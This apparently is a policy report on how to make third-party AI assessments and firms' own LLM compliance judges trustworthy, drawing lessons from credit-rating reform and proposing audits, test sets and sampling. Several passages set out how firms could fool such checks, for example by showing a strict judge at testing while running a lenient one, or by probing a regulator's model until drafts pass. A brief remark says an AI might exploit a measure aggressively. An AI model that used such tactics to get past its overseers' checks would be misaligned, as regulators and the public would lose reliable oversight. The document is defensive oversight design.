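*The Game Changer* finds signs that bond issuers had been paying for the legal benefits of a rating as well as the rater's opinion. If S&P and Moody's disagreed about whether a bond was investment grade, the issuer could ask for a third rating, typically from Fitch. After Dodd-Frank, companies near the investment-grade boundary were less likely to ask for one, and a third rating had a much weaker effect on borrowing costs when the first two fell on opposite sides of that boundary. The study concludes that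 third ratings became less informative, but bond prices also reflect legal benefits, so Fitch's ratings may have lost legal force without becoming less accurate.

Ratings kept their legal force in state insurance rules, and Drexler and Polacek found inflated private ratings in insurers' holdings. Removing the reward from one set of rules evidently doesn't remove it from the others.

The organisation Fathom promotes a scheme, described in its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, in which the government sets safety standards and licensed private organisations compete to verify whether AI systems meet them. Developers opt in to earn a trusted signal and "legal clarity". Developers don't set the standard, but combining a legal benefit with competition among verifiers could reward leniency. The government could reduce that risk by withdrawing licences from verifiers whose certified systems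 later failed, or by rewarding developers for taking part in an assessment instead of for passing it.

### Liability and its side effects

Dodd-Frank also made rating agencies easier to sue, effective immediately. Investors no longer had to show that an agency knew its rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy, only that it had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the security properly. The SEC could also bring claims against agencies more easily.

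Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, found no evidence that the Act made corporate bond ratings more accurate or informative. They compared ratings from July 2010 to May 2012 with earlier ones going back to 2006. After the Act, the odds that a bond got a speculative-grade rating were 19 per cent higher, other things being equal. The odds of a false warning, meaning a speculative-grade rating for a bond that didn't default within a year, were 84 per cent higher. Investors also reacted less to downgrades. The average fall in a bond's price after a downgrade shrank from 1.02 to 0.65 per cent, and the fall in the company's share price shrank from 2.46 to 1.25 per cent.

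Dimitrov and colleagues attribute this to one-sided penalties. An agency that rates a company investment grade may face a lawsuit if the company defaults, but hardly anyone challenges a speculative rating for a company that survives. The agency can therefore protect itself by lowering ratings whatever its analysts believe, and investors learn to discount its warnings.

An AI assessor could respond in the same way. Suppose it would owe $10 million for passing a system that breaks the rules but lose only $100,000 in goodwill for failing one that complies. It would then minimise its expected losses by failing any system with more than about a 1 per cent chance of a violation. If the actual harm was $1 million to the public from a false pass and $250,000 to the developer from a false alarm, the right cut-off would be 20 per cent. The over-cautious assessor would fail both a system with a 2 per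 cent chance of a violation and one with a 60 per cent chance, and nobody could tell from the verdicts which was riskier.

The evidence on ratings has some weaknesses. Most speculative-grade bonds don't default in any given year, so a "false" warning may have been right about the risk. The period also followed a deep recession, although the results held after controls for economic conditions. Removing ratings from federal rules might also have weakened reactions to downgrades, but federal agencies were still removing them in 2013, and the bond market's reaction to upgrades stayed the same. The odds of a false warning rose about eightfold in the industries where Fitch had the smallest share. This supports the reputation explanation, because Moody's and S&P had the most future income to protect in those industries.

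The results might also differ for products whose ratings were badly inflated to begin with. Dimitrov and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to structured finance, which includes CDOs. Liability also doesn't always make ratings less informative. *Regulation, asset complexity, and the informativeness of credit ratings* (Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, 2022) found that ratings became more informative after Dodd-Frank, but that the improvement depended on how complex the rated asset was.

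The firms that agencies rate bear some of the cost. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested significantly less after the Act than similar companies without ratings. A further downgrade would have been very expensive for them, and agencies had become more willing to issue one.

A stricter provision, section 939G, made rating agencies liable as experts for misstatements if their ratings appeared in the documents issuers file to sell securities. The agencies refused to let issuers include the ratings, the market for asset-backed securities quickly froze, and the SEC suspended the provision for those products. Illinois could face the same problem with its mandatory audits if the few qualified assessors thought the legal risk too great.

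Liability can also narrow the questions an assessor is willing to answer. The NTIA, a US agency that advises on technology policy, reports a commenter's view that if auditors can be liable for false assurance, AI audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. For instance, an assessor could safely confirm that a developer ran a promised test, without judging whether the test was good. The NTIA suggests that a healthy field may need liability for auditors but legal protection for independent researchers.

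EU law offers a less one-sided approach. Under ESMA's *Article 35a Civil liability*, investors can claim damages if a rating agency breaks certain rules intentionally or through gross negligence and this affects a rating. Issuers can claim too, so an agency may also have to pay for a rating that is too harsh. An AI law could similarly make assessors liable for misconduct, such as skipping a test or suppressing a finding, but not for every wrong verdict. This should deter deliberate leniency while giving honest assessors less reason to fail everyone.

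### Why the US never assigned raters

Section 939F of Dodd-Frank came close to ending issuers' choice of rating agency for structured products. Senator Al Franken had proposed that an independent body assign an agency to each deal. The final text, in the U.S. Code (2010), required the SEC to study the idea and then write a rule to prevent the issuer, sponsor or underwriter from selecting the agency that gave the initial rating. The SEC had to use the Senate's version of the system unless it found that an alternative would serve the public better.

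The SEC asked for comments in 2011 and reported to Congress on 18 December 2012. According to the law firm Orrick, the report considered assigning rating agencies, changing an existing rule on sharing data, or paying agencies in a way that rewarded accuracy. It endorsed none of these options and recommended a roundtable for supporters and critics to discuss the findings. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reports that SEC staff wanted more research before a decision. Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* records that the roundtable met on 14 May 2013. The SEC never adopted an assignment system.

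Congress made assignment the default but also let the SEC put off the choice by continuing to study it. Nobody tried assigned ratings, so the proposal's failure is weak evidence about whether they would have been better. A law meant to require assigned AI assessors would need to set a date on which assignment begins unless the regulator has adopted something else.

Rule 17g-5, the data-sharing rule, let issuers keep choosing their rating agency but tried to make a second opinion easier to get. As first proposed, it would have barred a hired agency from rating a structured product unless the issuer's data also went to others, including academics. The SEC hoped that independent analysis would expose inflated ratings and increase competition. Under the adopted version, the issuer shares the data with other recognised agencies, which can publish unsolicited ratings.

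The rule gives these agencies information but no income, and analysing a complex deal is expensive. An agency that published a harsh unpaid rating might also annoy a future client. The SEC was still considering how to change the rule in 2012, and one panel in the SEC's *Credit Ratings Roundtable* discussed whether the rule was encouraging unpaid ratings. For AI, a second assessor would probably need a grant as well as access to data.

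### The clearinghouse proposal

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research organisation, has proposed a similar assignment system for AI. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) sets out four steps:

1. Create a federal clearinghouse that gives the government direct oversight of AI auditing firms.
2. Accredit auditors formally, using clear minimum standards.
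3. Collect fees from developers that opt in, and use the money to support auditors, including new ones.
4. Have the clearinghouse assign an accredited auditor to each audit, so that developers can't choose.

The plan combines assignment with central payment, as the Gujarat trial did, but its four recommendations do not include back-checks. The clearinghouse could include them in its oversight, and it probably should, since Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another.

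The optional fee is the proposal's weakest part. A developer that expected a bad verdict could stay out or threaten to leave. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, losing one would cut the budget by a fifth, so the clearinghouse would have a reason to keep all five happy. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. The US board that oversees company auditors already relies on compulsory fees, mostly from listed companies.

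Tech Policy Press describes a simpler pooled fund, run by an independent manager partly to avoid antitrust problems when competitors pool money. The manager would fund only assessors that met criteria such as testing experience and strong internal security. The Meridian Institute ran an earlier AI Safety Fund in this way. Such a fund could start without new legislation, but it would change only who pays assessors, and companies would still control access to their models. OpenAI, for example, decides what access Transluce gets, even though Transluce takes no money from it.

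### Letting users or insurers pay

Customers and insurers could pay for assessments or insist on them before doing business. Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, has founded an institute, AVERI, to promote independent audits. The Decoder reports that business customers and insurers could push AI companies towards audits even without a legal requirement.

An insurer that had to pay for an AI system's failures would lose money if the system wrongly passed an assessment, unlike the insurers that gain from inflated private bond ratings. It should therefore want an accurate verdict, at least about the losses it covers.

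But insurers usually cap their payouts. Suppose a system has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $5 billion of damage, and its insurance policy pays at most $50 million. The expected damage is $5 million, but the insurer's expected loss is only $50,000, so the insurer has little reason to pay for a thorough assessment. Pressure from insurers is therefore more useful for ordinary business uses of AI than for catastrophic risks.

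If users pay for assessments instead, each can wait for another to pay. Bond investors who bought a ratings book could keep it to themselves for a while, but news that a widely used AI model had failed an audit would spread at once. Users also can't force a developer to give their assessor access to the model. Fortune (2026) reports that the EU's code of practice asks developers of models with systemic risks to give outside evaluators free access for testing. That access would make it more practical for users to pay for assessments.

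### Rotation and disclosure

Rotation limits how long an assessor can profit from pleasing one client. According to Zanev and Taillefer (2025), in *Securitisation 2025*, EU rules require two ratings for securitisations and consideration of at least one agency with no more than 10 per cent of the market. The rules also require rotation every four years for re-securitisations, which are securities backed by other securitised debt, as many CDOs were before 2008. The rotation rule has had little effect on the market because such products have been rare since the crisis.

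Other evidence for rotation is modest. Short and colleagues found slightly fewer recorded violations when an auditor had visited the factory before. Gujarat already limited auditors to three consecutive years with a plant, but that didn't stop false passes, because the plant could choose another lenient auditor. The EU's two-rating rule has a similar weakness, because issuers choose both agencies. Rotation also takes more work for a complex AI system than for a factory, since each new assessor has to learn the system. Rotation makes most sense when someone other than the developer picks the next assessor.

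Requiring developers to disclose every engagement is cheaper and directly addresses rating shopping. They would have to say whom they hired, what they asked them to assess, and whether they ended the work early. In comments to the NTIA, the accounting firm PwC recommended that companies disclose any outside assurance or explain that they had commissioned none. PwC sells such assurance, but the proposal would still help readers see when a company had no outside assessment. The NTIA also records suggestions to publish the terms and methods of each audit.

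Under rules the SEC adopted in 2014, issuers and underwriters of asset-backed securities must publish the findings and conclusions of any third-party due diligence report they obtain. A developer could get around a similar rule for AI assessments by asking assessors for informal opinions first and commissioning a report only from one that sounded friendly. Registering each engagement before the assessor sees the system would make this harder. But disclosure doesn't help if assessors match one another's leniency, as Moody's and S&P did with CDOs.

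### Registers, accreditation and public testers

Accreditation keeps out unskilled assessors, but it doesn't change what accredited ones gain from leniency. Gujarat's audit teams needed relevant degrees and regular certificates but still hid most violations. US credit rating agencies register with the SEC, but according to Kane (2020), who led the SEC's Office of Credit Ratings, the law doesn't let it regulate the substance of their ratings or their methods. Under this kind of registration, a regulator can punish an assessor for failing to disclose a conflict of interest but not for using a poor method.

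A register can still make other reforms work better, because a neutral body can assign assessors from it and those that fail back-checks can lose their licences. Under one version of California's auditor bill, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, the state would keep misconduct reports for ten years after an auditor left the register, which allows time for slow failures to be discovered. However, demanding requirements may shrink an already small field of assessors. Desai also warns that smaller developers may be unable to afford an expensive assurance process.

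Back-checks need an organisation that doesn't compete for the assessors' clients, and a public body is the obvious candidate. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST, the US standards agency, will grade models in selected areas using exclusive data, which makes it hard for developers to train for the test. But a good score wouldn't show that a developer followed its own safety plan, so a full back-check would have to repeat part of the original audit with the same access the original auditor had.

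The government could go further and have its own staff do every assessment. They wouldn't depend on fees from the firms they assess, but the US testing centre's troubles with leadership and publication show that government assessment can fail in other ways. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies that had revealed very little about how they test frontier models. The Federation of American Scientists objects to a separate federal process in which the National Security Agency helps set classified benchmarks and also decides which models meet them. If one organisation does both in secret, outsiders can't correct its mistakes.

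### What an assessment has to cover

Even a fully independent assessor can give a misleading pass if it asks the wrong question. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

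In an earlier report, the Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) set out conditions for an effective assessment:

- Whoever commissions it should start with a clear goal and match the assessor's independence to that goal.
- The questions should be specific enough to lead to action, but not so specific that they crowd out a broader inquiry.
- The assessor should disclose its methods, its assumptions and the version of the system it examined.
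- Everyone involved should be open about the recommendations and what happened as a result.

The condition about scope matters most when a neutral body assigns assessors, because a developer that can't choose its assessor might instead ask for an audit of only the risks it handles best. The assigning body should therefore set a minimum scope as well as pick the assessor. The condition about versions protects readers of the audit if the developer later retrains the model.

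### Objections to assigned assessors

A body could assign assessors at random from a short list of those with the right skills and no serious conflict of interest. Drawing from all assessors could send a specialist in cyberattacks to assess biological risks. Expertise is scarce, and the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* lists skills among the main problems in the assurance market, along with quality, access to information and innovation. But random assignment would make a difference even with four assessors on the list. If their leniency followed a bell curve, a developer that could choose the most lenient would get an assessor about one standard deviation more lenient, on average, than a random draw would give.

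More funding would also bring more people into assessment work. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre that could recruit from the same pool as industry while staying independent of commercial interests. The centre could supply back-checkers before there are enough private firms to cover every audit.

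Trade secrets are a more serious difficulty because good assessment depends on private information. Dodd-Frank ended rating agencies' exemption from a rule that bars companies from sharing such information selectively. *How Dodd-Frank’s Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports that companies then shared less undisclosed bad news with the agencies, and downgrades became less timely. Developers would have to give assigned AI assessors access to private information, and the assessors would have a duty of confidentiality and face penalties for leaks. A developer should be able to object to an assessor with ties to a competitor, but not to choose the replacement.

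Developers might also capture the assigning body by pressing it to accredit their favourites, and politicians might do so by pressing it to exclude assessors they dislike. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with AI risk. The US board that oversees company auditors is a common model for AI proposals. The Trump administration reconfigured that board in February and gave it new leadership, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026).

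The FAS argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, yet its clearinghouse would depend on a federal agency. A public lottery would leave little room for favouritism in individual assignments, but officials could still decide who entered the draw. Published accreditation criteria, reasons for each refusal and a right of appeal would make interference easier to see.

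Assessors who don't have to win clients may work less carefully, a danger Bolton and colleagues also found in paying rating agencies in advance. Random assignment therefore needs back-checks, and it also lowers the penalty required for those checks to deter leniency. Suppose a developer's assessor would gain $400,000 in future business from a lenient verdict, a public body back-checks one audit in five, and a back-check exposes half of the lenient verdicts it examines. The chance of exposure is 10 per cent, so the penalty must exceed $4 million to make leniency unprofitable. Random assignment would remove the future business, leaving perhaps $50,000 that the assessor could save by skimping on the work. A penalty just over $500,000 would then be enough.

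The assigning body could also give more work to assessors whose verdicts are confirmed when checked, so that assessors compete on accuracy. But with ten frontier audits a year, checking one in five would produce only two comparisons, far too few to rank the assessors. A public body would do better to repeat part of every audit, without telling the assessor in advance which part.

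## Options for compliance models that firms tune themselves

Randomly assigning assessors can't help when a firm judges its own compliance, because the firm still controls the model, the labels and the threshold. A regulator can instead test the model, check its verdicts or limit the benefit a firm gets from a favourable verdict. That limit matters more now that legal scholars have proposed giving firms credit for using compliance AI.

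### Legal credit for using a compliance model

O'Keefe and Frazier suggest three kinds of credit for firms that properly use a compliance model approved by the regulator. Inspectors might visit less often or less intrusively. In an enforcement case, the law might presume the firm complied while using the model, unless someone proved otherwise. Or a statute might treat proper use as conclusive evidence of reasonable care, which would rule out negligence suits. Their shorter article, *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), gives regulators a good reason to want such models. Firms commonly submit inaccurate or outdated information under existing rules, and many agencies can't afford to pursue those firms.

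The credit would come with conditions. A firm would lose it if it gave the model incomplete or misleading information, or knowingly manipulated the model into a false pass. The model should resist manipulation, and the regulator should be confident that it achieves the intended safety results in real use. O'Keefe and Frazier would also like several vendors to compete, so that small firms can afford the service.

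These conditions deal better with cheating than with unintended drift toward leniency. Staff who correct only false alarms make the model more lenient without knowingly manipulating it. Competition between vendors would keep prices down, but it would also let firms shop for the most lenient approved model.

On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), the host asked about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. Frazier replied that the problem requires some reward, and that their proposal wouldn't necessarily reward firms or relieve them of other regulation. That is a fair answer for the paper's main idea of delaying some AI rules until software can handle compliance cheaply, but not for the proposal to offer legal presumptions and fewer inspections, which are rewards. O'Keefe called Goodhart problems "endemic" and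 said that AI might exploit a measure more aggressively than people do. He left it to legislators and regulators to choose good measures, perhaps using AI to help find weak ones.

Such rewards would make a lenient judge more profitable unless the regulator also checked the judge. In the earlier illustration, loosening the judge saved the firm $33,000 in staff time per 1,000 cases and let through 30 more violations, each with a possible penalty of $50,000. If outsiders discover 4 per cent of missed violations, expected penalties rise by $60,000 and the firm loses money by loosening the judge. If fewer inspections halve the chance of discovery, expected penalties rise by only $30,000 and the firm gains $3,000. A legal presumption that defeated half of the remaining cases would increase that gain to $18,000.

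### What regulators ask for now

Recent guidance contains many of the necessary checks, but little of it applies to judges built on language models. The most detailed is *Annex 22*, a draft on AI in medicines manufacturing from PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates. It covers models that, for example, accept or reject products, but it says companies should not use language models where patient safety, product quality or data integrity directly depends on them.

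GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the European Medicines Agency is reassessing that exclusion and planned a workshop on the draft annex for summer 2026. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) reports that the annex was still a draft in August. Meanwhile, regulators can act under existing rules. In April, the US Food and Drug Administration devoted a subsection of a warning letter to inappropriate use of AI, according to Scilife, a software vendor.

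US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models in the same month. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the principle of "effective challenge" by independent experts but sets no enforceable standards and leaves out generative AI. Supervisors can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering, the kind of system that US Bancorp misused. The agencies promised to ask for information about banks' use of AI, but in July CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

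### A test set the firm never sees

A regulator could keep its own labelled cases, test each firm's model on them and approve only models that make few enough mistakes. A PIC/S draft describes how to keep such test data secret. The model's developers never get access to the data, a log records everyone who opens or changes it, and no copies exist elsewhere. Staff who may have seen the data can work on the model only alongside a colleague who hasn't. However, the draft leaves the test data with the company, which could then change the labels.

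The draft also sensibly suggests that, to pass, a model should perform at least as well as the process it replaces. A broker would have to find out how many violations its human supervisors miss before claiming its model was good enough.

Even a secret test set loses its value if a firm can keep submitting new versions of its judge. Suppose the set contains 100 violations and a firm submits 20 versions, each of which catches 60 per cent of violations in general. If the results vary independently, the best version will appear to catch about 69 per cent. The regulator can limit the number of attempts, tell the firm only whether it passed, and replace the cases regularly. New cases also keep the test up to date with new products and slang, but paying experts to label them is expensive.

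A firm might also submit a strict judge for the test and use a lenient one in daily operations, or raise the threshold after approval. To catch this, the regulator could plant known violations in the firm's ordinary workload, with safeguards to stop anyone from publishing them. In the illustration, the retuned judge would pass about 20 of 50 planted violations, and the first judge would pass about five.

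### Both error rates, for each kind of case

A regulator that relies on a single accuracy figure can approve the wrong model. In the illustration, a regulator requiring 95 per cent accuracy would reject the first model and approve the retuned one, which misses four times as many violations.

O'Keefe and Frazier avoid this in a sample clause for deciding when an AI rule should take effect. The clause requires a tool whose false positive and false negative rates are each at most 1 per cent. Neither judge in the illustration would qualify. PIC/S is less strict. It lists measures of both kinds of error alongside accuracy and F1, and lets the company choose. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that researchers report both error rates with confidence intervals and explain how they measured them.

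A regulator that knows both rates can also estimate how many of a firm's cases really comply, using the kind of correction that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends:

share compliant = (share passed − share of violations passed) ÷ (share of compliant cases passed − share of violations passed)

The retuned judge passes 40 per cent of violations and 99 per cent of compliant cases, which comes to 93.1 per cent of all cases. With these rates, the formula gives the correct compliance rate of 90 per cent (53.1 ÷ 59). If the regulator still used the first judge's error rates, it would get 97.8 per cent (83.1 ÷ 85). Violations would seem to have fallen from 10 per cent of cases to about 2 per cent, even though only the judge had changed. The firm therefore has to measure the error rates again after every retuning.

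A good overall error rate can also hide poor results on one type of material. US litigation offers a close parallel, because each side must hand over relevant documents and often trains the software that searches for them. A missed document harms only the opponent. *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, 2022) gives the example of a company with 800 relevant technical reports and 200 relevant emails, whose software finds 700 of the reports and 50 of the emails. The overall rate of 75 per cent would usually be considered adequate, but the software has missed three-quarters of the emails, which may hold quite different evidence. A compliance judge could similarly do well on formal advertisements and badly on chat messages, so the regulator needs a separate error rate for each.

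Guha and colleagues conclude that such abuse is possible but largely preventable, partly because the opposing lawyers can demand better statistics and question witnesses. A customer who reads a misleading advertisement has no lawyer to examine the firm's compliance model, so the regulator would have to examine it.

### Sampling the cases that passed

A regulator can also check real verdicts by having independent reviewers read a random sample of the cases that a judge passed. In the illustration, the retuned judge passes 931 cases, of which 40 are violations, so a sample of 200 should contain about 200 × 40/931 = 8.6 violations. The first judge passes 865 cases, of which 10 are violations, so a sample of the same size should contain about 2.3.

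The regulator might open an investigation whenever reviewers find six or more. By the Poisson approximation, a standard formula for counts of infrequent events, this rule would trigger an investigation of the retuned judge about 86 per cent of the time and of the first judge about 3 per cent of the time. The exact figures are slightly better, at nearly 90 per cent and about 1 per cent, because the sample covers a large part of all the passed cases. With a sample of 100 and a threshold of four, the same approximation gives 62 per cent for the retuned judge and still 3 per cent for the first.

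These results depend on violations being fairly common and on reviewers agreeing about what counts as one.

| Situation | Retuned judge: expected finds | Chance of six or more | First judge: expected finds | Chance of six or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original illustration | 8.6 | 86% | 2.3 | 3% |
| Only 1 case in 100 is a violation | 0.8 | Under 0.1% | 0.2 | Almost none |
| Reviewers wrongly mark 2% of compliant cases as violations | 12.4 | 98% | 6.3 | 60% |
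| The firm gets 30 missed violations reclassified as borderline | 2.1 | 2% | 2.3 | 3% |

If violations are rare, the regulator needs a much larger sample. When 1 case in 100 is a violation, it would have to read about 2,100 of the cases the retuned judge passed to expect to find the original figure of 8.6 missed violations. It could save effort by concentrating on cases that fell just short of being flagged, as US Bancorp's investigators did, or by planting violations, which works however rare the real ones are.

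Disputes over labels can harm either the firm or the regulator. Reviewers who are slightly too strict would put the first judge under investigation more often than not. If a firm could persuade the regulator that 30 of the 40 missed violations were borderline, the retuned judge would look no worse than the first one. Counting only violations on which two reviewers agree would protect honest firms, but it would exclude many of the borderline cases where leniency has most of its effect. A better precaution is to mix cases passed by the old and new versions without telling reviewers which version passed each case. An overly strict reviewer would then add similar numbers of false finds to both, so the difference between the versions would still be informative.

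The regulator should sample some flagged cases as well as passed ones. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of litigation-technology specialists, warns that a sample of rejected documents alone can overstate how much a search found. Similarly, a firm that counted false alarms as violations caught would overstate its judge's catch rate. The regulator should also draw the samples itself, from a list of everything the firm sent out, or it would miss material that never reached the judge.

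### A record of every version

A firm could be required to keep every version of its compliance model that it trained, including rejected ones, with the labels, test results and threshold for each version and the reasons for each change. An outsider could then run old and new versions on the same cases to see whether the firm had repeatedly chosen the more lenient one. PIC/S asks for part of this by requiring companies to document any change to a tested model or the process around it, decide whether to test again, and justify a decision not to.

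The record needs to include choices that look purely technical. In a small experiment, Guha and colleagues hid one relevant document among 1,329 irrelevant ones and trained a search model by labelling one document at a time. The model confidently misclassified the relevant document until about the 400th round. Someone who knew this could have stopped at round 300 and justified it as saving labour. The record would include the stopping point, but only someone who could continue the training would see why it mattered.

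Firms that rent a model may be unable to keep a copy. The Leap Blog (2026) points out that rented AI models change continuously and that even the institution using one can't fully inspect it. A firm could choose a model it can download and store, or require its supplier to preserve each version for later tests.

A complete record can also discourage a firm from learning about its own risks. In *Regulating a Model*, Leitner and Yilmaz (2016) give an example in which a bank can invest $1 million in a project whose average return depends on which of four equally likely states occurs. The project loses $800,000 in one state, loses $200,000 in two others and gains $600,000 in the fourth. The regulator wants the bank to invest only in the fourth. The bank's shareholders would also gain from investing in one of the states where the project loses $200,000, because lenders would bear much of the loss.

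The bank can build a precise model that identifies the state, or a crude one that only rules out the worst. If the regulator can see every model, a precise one would restrict the bank to investing in the fourth state, so the bank builds only the crude model and invests in the other three states, for an average gain of $50,000 across all four. If the bank can keep a precise model private, it shows the regulator the crude one but uses the precise one to avoid a $200,000 loss that would hurt its own shareholders. The average gain rises to $100,000, so the regulator gets a better result by letting the bank keep the precise model private.

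Leitner and Yilmaz find that full monitoring is still best when a bank gains so much from good information that it will produce it anyway, or so little that the regulator would have to give up nearly all monitoring to encourage it. A firm that uses a compliance judge in its daily work will probably keep developing it even under full monitoring. The tests it is most likely to drop are voluntary ones for false passes, since the results could be used against it. A regulator could encourage these tests by reducing penalties when a firm uses them to find a violation, then reports and corrects it.

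### Who does the tuning

A firm could give control of the labels and threshold to staff whose pay and budgets don't depend on the number of flags. The Federal Reserve recommends assigning responsibilities clearly and accounting for conflicts of interest, such as different incentives in the teams that build and validate a model. It also says the quality of validation depends more on how rigorous the review is than on how the teams are organised. US Bancorp's validations, which a colleague merely signed, support that view.

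Staff in a separate department still work for the same firm, and they may know how many investigators it can afford. An outside supplier has no campaigns to protect but wants its contract renewed, and customers can easily compare suppliers by how many flags their products raise. US Bancorp's software vendor recommended a fixed number of alerts. Tying the pay of whoever tunes the model to the model's results on the regulator's test would help more than moving the work to another department, as long as the results count false passes as well as false alarms.

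### A second judge run by the regulator

A regulator with its own judge model could recheck every case that a firm's judge had passed and send only the disagreements to human reviewers. Suppose the regulator's model catches 90 per cent of violations, wrongly flags 5 per cent of compliant cases, and makes its mistakes independently of the firm's judge. Of the 931 cases that the retuned judge passed, the regulator's model would flag about 81, including 36 of the 40 missed violations. Reviewers would read less than half as many cases as in the random sample of 200 and find about four times as many violations.

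That is probably too optimistic. The violations that one judge misses are often the hard ones, and two judges built on the same general-purpose model are likely to miss the same ones. The regulator should use a different underlying model and keep drawing some random samples to find violations that both judges miss.

A regulator should also be careful about giving firms access to its model. O'Keefe and Frazier imagine a firm's compliance model querying a regulator's model for guidance and getting an answer almost instantly. This could settle honest questions about a rule, but if the answers judged actual drafts, a firm could also keep rewriting an advertisement until it passed. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge a similar danger in their own sample clause, where someone could train a dangerous AI system against the tool meant to detect such systems. A regulator could answer questions with one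 model and check finished cases with another that firms can't query.

### One judge for a whole industry

If every firm had to use the same judge with the same threshold, none could choose a lenient one or tune its own. Verdicts would also be easier to compare between firms. But every firm would also repeat the judge's mistakes. The Federal Reserve warns banks about this kind of risk when several of their models rely on the same assumptions, data or methods.

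Suppose ten firms use the same misleading phrase, and any judge has a 10 per cent chance of missing it. If each firm has its own judge and the judges' errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss the phrase is one in ten billion, and any firm that catches it can alert the regulator. If the firms share one judge, there is a one in ten chance that the phrase gets through at all of them, with no flag at any firm to reveal the mistake. The average number of misses is the same in both cases, but each miss by the shared judge affects all ten firms at once. Marketers would also be able to tailor their wording to a single, unchanging judge.

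With a single judge, firms would also lose the benefits of honest tuning, such as adapting the model to their own documents. GARP, a professional association for risk managers, describes a related problem when supervisors compare banks' models. A bank with a better method has to explain why its estimates of risk are lower, and many banks shelve such improvements because they don't want to seem to be hiding something. An industry could limit the damage by letting firms add stricter checks of their own and by running a rival model on a sample of cases.

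### A floor under the firm's own judge

A compliance rule similar to the output floor for banks could let a firm use its own judge, provided that judge raises at least 80 per cent as many flags as a standard judge on the same cases. If the standard were the first judge in the illustration, which raises 135 flags, the minimum would be 108. The retuned judge would fail because it raises only 69.

A much better judge that caught the same 90 violations with only nine false alarms would also fall below the floor, because it would raise only 99 flags. The floor would penalize it for passing compliant advertisements, while the retuned judge could meet the minimum by flagging another 39 of them. A firm can add such pointless flags at little expense, whereas required capital is expensive for a bank however the requirement arises.

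The floor should therefore apply to violations caught on an independently labelled test set. If a firm's judge had to catch at least 90 per cent as many violations as the standard judge, the minimum would be 81. The better judge would pass with 90 and the retuned judge would fail with 60, whatever their total number of flags. Firms could still reduce false alarms freely. But this floor needs the same secret, well-labelled cases as the regulator's test, and it can't correct for violations that the standard judge also misses.

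### How much a pass should count

The simplest way to limit the legal weight of a model's judgment is to let a firm act on a pass but give it no defence if the pass is wrong. FINRA's proposal for brokers is close to this. The firm still faces the same penalty for a missed violation, but it has no extra reason to adopt a good model, which matters if the alternative is a tired employee or no review at all.

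A regulator that wanted to encourage firms to use compliance models could give credit for a limited period, and only for the version and kinds of cases it had tested. Changing the threshold or training the model further would end the credit until the firm passed a new test. The scheme could exclude vague rules, since experts might never agree on how to label cases under them. A pass could reduce fines without blocking claims by customers, who had no say in choosing the model. A conclusive defence would be the riskiest form of credit, because it would hold even against strong evidence that the model had failed.

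The credit can discourage firms from loosening their judges if they lose it when a judge fails a check. Suppose the credit is worth $50,000 per 1,000 cases, and the regulator withdraws it whenever an investigation prompted by a sample of 200 passes confirms that the judge was too lenient. With an 86 per cent chance of being caught, a firm that loosened its judge would expect to lose $43,000, more than the $33,000 it saved in staff time, even if it never paid a penalty for a violation. If the extra violations were worth another $60,000 to the firm, the credit would have to be worth more than about $108,000 to outweigh the combined gain. A firm that received the credit merely for owning an approved model would not risk losing it by loosening that model.
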